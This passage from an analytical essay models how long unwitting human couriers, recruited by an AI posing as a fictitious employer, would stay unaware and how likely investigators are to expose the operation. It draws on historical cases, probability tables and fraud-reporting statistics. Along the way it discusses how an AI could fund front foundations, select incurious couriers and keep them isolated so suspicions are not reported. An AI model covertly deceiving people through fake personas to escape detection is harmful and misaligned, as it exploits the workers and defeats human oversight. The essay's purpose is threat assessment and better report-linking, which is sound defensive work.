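In 1964 Wright Patman, a congressman investigating tax-exempt foundations, had publicly named several funds as channels for CIA money. Researchers could then look for those names among the association's donors. This information alone had not exposed the arrangement, but it made Wood's story easier to check.

The CIA's arrangement with the student association lasted fifteen years. A student who joined in 1953 and graduated in 1957 had to stay unaware for those four years to be useful to the CIA, and what that person believed in 1965 made little difference. The association replaced its unwitting members every few years without having to recruit, because new students arrived each autumn. Reshipping gangs, by contrast, had to place another advertisement to replace their mules.

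An AI with enough money could perhaps become a secret donor to an existing organisation. It would need foundations that passed for real ones, with bank accounts and people to sign for them. Nobody inside the organisation might need to know, since a donor can influence a charity simply by choosing which projects to pay for. The CIA could have worked this way, but it repeatedly told new officers about its role and accepted the risk that one of them would talk. It evidently thought that money alone did not give it enough control. Chinese intelligence seems to have reached a similar conclusion about the army officer. Both services used unwitting people but wanted the most valuable ones to know.

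### Why the known cases mislead

The table, like the counts of Russian recruits, leaves out everyone whose work nobody discovered. They probably include the people who stayed unaware longest, and the known cases don't show how many there are.

The table also leaves out people who saw through the offer at once. In *Has foreign intelligence taken over job web sites?*, Saunders, an analyst who writes about geopolitics, described one such offer. Somebody who claimed to represent a foreign energy and climate firm emailed him and asked him to write papers for its clients. The recruiter wanted information from his private contacts, avoided phone and video calls and would not describe the clients. Saunders asked a more experienced friend whether he was being paranoid, then refused and gave the emails to the FBI. He did no tasks, so the table would not include him. Nor would it include any of Yeo's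 400 applicants who dropped out because something felt wrong. Similarly, nobody recorded how many of Luna's applicants realised during the call that they were talking to an AI.

Leaving out undiscovered couriers makes periods of unawareness seem shorter than they are, while leaving out people like Saunders makes them seem longer. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

The known cases also probably over-represent dramatic single tasks compared with dull repeated ones, which are more like what Ilse does. An airport murder or a burning bomber is certain to be investigated, and the investigators then find the people who were used. Quiet work is discovered mainly by chance, as when a rival hacked SWAT or a student president confided in his fundraiser.

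These people may also have lied about what they knew. The Associated Press noted that Aisyah and Huong faced the death penalty if convicted of murder, but not if they had lacked the intent to kill, so claiming ignorance was the obvious defence whether or not it was true. In the South China Morning Post's *Siti Aisyah recalls how an innocent prank went horribly wrong*, Aisyah later said, "I had no idea what I had done", but she would have said the same if she were guilty. The lorry drivers had just as strong a reason to tell Russian investigators that they knew nothing, and Yeo's report writers had careers to protect.

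Other people have reasons to deny that anyone was ignorant. Prosecutors need to prove intent, and the Malaysian police maintained that the women knew what they were doing. Premise was defending its reputation when it argued that its contributors understood the arrangement. An assessor should give more weight to what people wrote before anything went wrong, such as Aisyah's Facebook post or the mule's repeated questions about payday. Even these need careful reading. The mule's messages convincingly show that the mule believed the wages were real, but they don't show what the mule thought about the parcels.

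The durations should not be averaged, because they also have different causes. North Korea, Ukraine and the reshipping gangs each chose when their helpers would learn the truth, or at least knew roughly when it would happen. Six weeks of pranks and 30 days of parcels are therefore closer to minimum figures for people who really were deceived. The student association's 15 years should not be treated as the maximum, because no member had to stay both useful and unaware for anything like that long, and the association had real work to do and officers who knew where the money came from. The closest match for someone in Ilse's position, doing repeated errands for an employer that exists only on paper, is the reshipping mules, who stayed unaware for about a month in the documented cases.

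## Estimating the time to awareness and to exposure

Neither the documented cases nor a simple calculation can show how long someone like Ilse would stay unaware, but the calculation can show what that time depends on. All the inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often an ordinary errand makes an unwitting person suspicious.

### The chance that nobody becomes suspicious

Let $h$ be the chance that a single task makes a person suspicious, and suppose for now that it is the same for every task and every person. "Suspicious" here means a doubt that lasts, unlike the passing doubts of the volunteers in the week-long trust experiment. The chance that Ilse has no such doubt after $n$ tasks is

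$$(1-h)^n$$

and the chance that none of $N$ people has one after $n$ tasks each is

$$(1-h)^{nN}$$

If $h$ is 1% and Ilse makes 20 deliveries, she has an 82% chance of staying unaware. If 30 couriers make 20 deliveries each, the chance that all 30 stay unaware is only 0.2%, and on average somebody would become suspicious six times over the 600 deliveries. An AI could therefore be quite good at keeping any one courier unaware and still be almost certain to fail with at least one of the 30.

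### From suspicion to exposure

A suspicious courier does not expose anything by herself. Ilse might resign, tell her sister, or decide that the money is too good to lose. For investigators to identify the principal, someone has to report the suspicion and someone else has to link the report to the operation. If $r$ is the share of suspicions that people report and $k$ is the share of reports that investigators link, the chance of exposure is

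$$1-(1-hrk)^{nN}$$

Suppose one task in 100 raises suspicion, people report one suspicion in ten, and investigators link one report in ten to the operation. Each task then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the operation, and 600 tasks together have a chance of about 6%. If investigators link half the reports, the chance over 600 tasks rises to about 26%.

With the first set of figures, somebody becomes suspicious 99.8% of the time, but the operation is exposed only 6% of the time. The two events also differ greatly in timing. The table shows when each becomes more likely than not, assuming every courier does one task a week and the AI replaces anyone who leaves.

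| Event | Tasks needed | One courier | Thirty couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | 69 | 16 months | Just over two weeks |
| Exposure, if investigators link half the reports | 1,386 | 27 years | 11 months |
| Exposure, if they link one report in ten | 6,931 | 133 years | 4 years and 5 months |

The 133 years means only that, if these inputs were right, an operation with a single courier would probably end for some other reason first.

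### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from 30 couriers, 20 tasks each, $h$ of 1%, and one in ten for both reporting and linking.

| Change | Chance that all stay unaware | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 6% |
| $h$ is 0.1% | 55% | 0.6% |
| $h$ is 5% | Almost zero | 26% |
| People report one suspicion in 25 | 0.2% | 2% |
| People report half their suspicions | 0.2% | 26% |
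| Investigators link one report in 100 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Investigators link half the reports | 0.2% | 26% |
| Ten couriers instead of thirty | 13% | 2% |

The chance that everyone stays unaware depends only on $h$ and the number of tasks, and it is extremely sensitive to $h$. An assessor who thinks $h$ is 0.1% and one who thinks it is 1% will disagree completely about whether thirty people can all stay unaware, and no evidence shows which of them is right.

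The chance of exposure depends on the product of all the inputs, so while it is small, doubling any one of them roughly doubles it. The inputs that matter most are $h$ and the share of reports that investigators link, because either could plausibly be ten times higher or lower. The share that people report is somewhat better known, at least for other crimes.

### Real figures for reporting and linking

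ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found that people in England and Wales reported one in eight frauds and about one in 25 computer misuse offences to the police or the national reporting centre. More recently, ONS estimated 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, while the new reporting service, Report Fraud, received 348,944 reports directly. That is roughly one in 13, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same victims. One in ten is therefore a reasonable starting point for the reporting rate.

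Ilse, however, is not a fraud victim, since she has been paid on time and has lost nothing. City of London Police encourages anyone who believes they have been a victim to use its Report Fraud service, but she might not think this includes her. She may also fear prosecution. On the other hand, a ministry stamp in a torn envelope is more alarming than a strange charge on a bank card, especially when the bank refunds the charge.

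There are no comparable figures for linking. The nearest ones measure whether anybody looked at a report at all.

- European banks flagged almost a million suspicious transactions in 2014, and police investigated one in ten, according to BusinessLIVE's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017).
- American banks must report large cash transactions automatically. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023 in the main government database.
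- The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* shows that about 4% of recorded fraud and computer misuse offences went to a police force for investigation.

None of these percentages should go straight into the formula, because a detective can open a report about Harbour Documents without connecting it to anything, and a computer can match two account numbers in reports nobody has opened. Most of the American cash reports describe legal business, so there was often no reason to open them. But assuming that investigators link half of all reports would be optimistic, since they seem to look at about a tenth or fewer.

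The British figures also show that the share can change quickly. The number of frauds sent to police forces doubled in a year, from 24,870 to 50,715, after the national bureau changed how it selected them. One very large case accounts for some of the increase, which is also somewhat encouraging, because the bureau can combine hundreds of reports into one package if it believes the same people are behind them.

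### When suspicion rises or falls

The chance of suspicion is unlikely to stay the same from Ilse's first delivery to her hundredth. It might rise as oddities accumulate, since a second cancelled coffee with Mr Brandt is stranger than the first. It might instead fall as the wages keep arriving and the job becomes routine. If $h_i$ is the chance on task $i$, the chance that she is still unaware after $n$ tasks is

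$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

The table compares three patterns. In the first, $h$ is always 1%. In the second, it starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each task. In the third, it starts at 5% and each task's chance is four-fifths of the one before.

| Pattern | Unaware after 20 tasks | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| Rising | 81% | 27% | 0.5% |
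| Falling | 78% | 78% | 78% |

After 20 weeks the three groups are almost impossible to tell apart. By two years, nearly everyone in the second group has become suspicious, but hardly anyone in the third has become suspicious since the early weeks. Nearly all the evidence comes from short jobs, so it can't settle whether someone like Ilse would last for years.

The average chance of becoming suspicious on each task can also fall without anyone becoming more trusting. Suppose half the couriers never notice anything and the other half have a 2% chance of becoming suspicious on each task. The average starts at 1% but falls as the observant couriers drop out. After 100 tasks, 57% of the original group are still unaware, compared with 37% if every courier had a constant 1% chance. An AI that deliberately kept incurious couriers would lower the average sooner.

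### When people talk or the personas fail together

The formulas treat each task as independent, which is wrong if couriers know each other or talk to anyone else. Suppose Ilse tells four friends that she is worried, and each of the five has a one in ten chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 41%, rather than the 10% if she had told no one. The formulas also leave out friends and station guards, who may notice something before she does.

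Talking can also ease suspicion. Ilse may stop worrying if her sister tells her that lots of firms use lockers now. Still, an operation whose couriers are isolated probably has a lower $r$ than one whose couriers share a group chat, even if the same thoughts occur to both groups.

An operation whose personas fail together from a shared cause is more likely to have a completely clean record for a while. Thirty couriers might all read the same news story about an AI that posed as an employer, or all miss their wages when a bank freezes the account that pays them. If the average stays at six suspicions in 600 tasks but they always come in batches of six, there is one batch on average, and the chance of no suspicions is about 37%, compared with 0.2% when they arise separately. When the operation does fail, six people start asking questions in the same week about the same thing, and their reports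 should be much easier to connect.

An investigator might also discover the shared account or server without a courier's help. If the chance of this is 1% each week, the total chance of exposure over 20 weeks rises from 6%, the risk from couriers alone, to 23%.

Linking may also require at least two reports, because a single odd story about a locker has nothing to match. An AI with one courier might never generate a second report. The chance of two or more reports is about 12% with 600 tasks and 98% with 6,000. If linking does work this way, the share of reports that investigators link is not constant, and large operations are in much more danger of exposure than the simple formula implies.

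### Why Grimes's model does not fit

The best-known calculation of this kind is about people who share a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that huge hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come out. The model assumes that conspirators try to hide what they are doing and that one leak from any of them is enough to expose it. If $N$ people know the secret and each has a chance $p$ of leaking it in a year, the chance of failure within $t$ years is

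$$L=1-e^{-\phi t},\qquad \phi=1-(1-p)^N$$

Grimes estimated $p$ from three real scandals. The lowest estimate, about four in a million, came from the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes deliberately favoured the conspirators by assuming that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about it. At the PRISM rate, a secret kept by about 2,500 people has a 5% chance of coming out within five years. The estimate from a scandal in the FBI's forensic laboratory was 60 times higher, so a secret kept by only about 42 people would have the same chance of coming out in that time.

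With thirty couriers and the lowest rate, this model gives a chance of exposure of about one in 8,000 a year. The illustrative figures above give 14% for the same thirty people working weekly for a year. The model looks so favourable because it assumes couriers are as discreet as people who had a secret to protect and careers to lose, and Ilse has neither.

Even that calculation misuses the model. Grimes wrote that if some participants did not know about the deception, only those with adequate knowledge would count towards $N$. Ilse and the other 29 couriers would then count as zero, and the model would predict that the operation never fails. Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, which is the main way an operation with no human insiders could be exposed. Ilse can also reveal much less than Snowden, who could reveal the programme, because she knows only a locker, an address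 and the name of a fictitious man.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected to the model even for ordinary conspiracies. He argued that we can't learn about undiscovered conspiracies from three exposed ones, that counting all of an institution's employees is a poor way to estimate how many know a secret, and that people often disregard leaks. Hagen quoted the philosopher M Dentith, who pointed out that some members of a conspiracy may be "lackeys, goons or even unwitting conspirators". Dentith also argued that the people who exposed Grimes's three cases had worked nearby and found out, rather than taken part in the conspiracies.

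This makes those cases more useful here than the model built on them. According to Grimes, Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI laboratory, wrote his superiors several hundred letters about its unsound methods between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored the letters. The scandal became public in 1998, so Whitehurst was aware of the problem for about six years before exposure. His is a clear case of a high $r$ and a very low $k$.

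Grimes's original curves showed the chance of failure falling as conspirators died or left. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced them with curves that only rise, since a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Similarly, couriers who leave Harbour Documents take their memories and messages with them, so an AI can't remove the risk of exposure by replacing them.

The other concerns how the chance of a leak changes over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, describes leaking as "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept quiet for ten years is as likely to talk next year as someone who learned the secret yesterday. That is doubtful for conspirators and more doubtful for Ilse. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) on the original paper, Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published models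 with changing probabilities as early as 1972. Such models can also use data from people who left before they noticed anything. If a mule was still unaware when the gang dropped her on day 30, her time to awareness is recorded as "at least 30 days" rather than 30.

### Which reports to collect and connect

Labour platforms, banks, police and AI companies each see a different part of an operation like Harbour Documents. Most could record more than they do, but comparing what they already have would probably help more.

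| Who might notice | A report worth keeping | What could connect it to others | How a missed pattern would look afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour platforms | A worker complains that a client will not explain an errand | Payment details and repeated wording | Complaints about five clients lead to one payment card |
| Banks | A firm pays regular wages but seems to have no customers | The source of its money and the other people it pays | Three banks questioned the same firm, and each accepted its answer |
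| Police | A courier reports a strange job but no loss | Lockers, addresses and account numbers | Closed reports from different towns name the same locker |
| AI companies | One customer's account writes to workers as several different employers | Messages that workers have handed to the police | The company closed one account for a minor breach and left the rest running |

Ilse's job would pass a filter that checks only the advertisement, so her complaint to the platform might be more informative than the advertisement. Platforms should keep complaints even when the worker was paid and no rule was broken. Similarly, police should have a way to record reports that involve no victim and no loss.

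Organisations also don't always share reports with each other. An earlier GAO review found that some American agencies without direct access to banks' reports might not know the reports existed. In Britain, according to the ONS, two industry bodies passed only some of their fraud reports to the national bureau before December 2025. One of them, Cifas, now shares every report of a possible crime.

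The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) describes a "fragmented data landscape" in which nobody has a shared, current picture of fraud. It commits £31 million to an Online Crime Centre that brings together data from police, intelligence agencies, banks, and telecoms and technology companies. The National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025/2026* credits similar cooperation with producing more than 100 pieces of financial intelligence for law enforcement in a year. These efforts target fraud and cybercrime, but an account number that links thirty fraud victims could also link thirty couriers.

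Linking half the reports would produce many false matches, though. Suppose 100 of a million reports concern an AI's operation. A matching system that finds half of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would make 50 correct matches and about 10,000 false ones. Investigators would need a second check, such as a shared bank account, before they questioned anybody, and honest firms with odd delivery arrangements would still attract attention. Pooling the data would also let more officials look at the private affairs of people who have done nothing wrong.

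The best time to replace the invented inputs would be after an exposure, when investigators could ask every courier when they first had doubts and whom they told, then search old files for the reports. This would give estimates of all three inputs. For example, if thirty couriers had done 20 tasks each and none had ever been suspicious, it would be hard to believe that $h$ was above 0.5%. Investigators would need to record when each doubt began as well as when the report arrived. Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) attributes part of a 31% rise in reports of investment fraud to when victims realised what had happened.

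Before any such exposure, an absence of linked reports is weak evidence that nothing is going on. With the starting figures, an operation of 600 tasks goes unexposed 94% of the time, so twenty quiet weeks should barely change anyone's opinion. The operation would probably survive several suspicious couriers, as long as each of them told a different person and nobody compared the stories, so an assessor who took the 0.2% chance that all thirty couriers stay unaware as its chance of survival would underestimate it.
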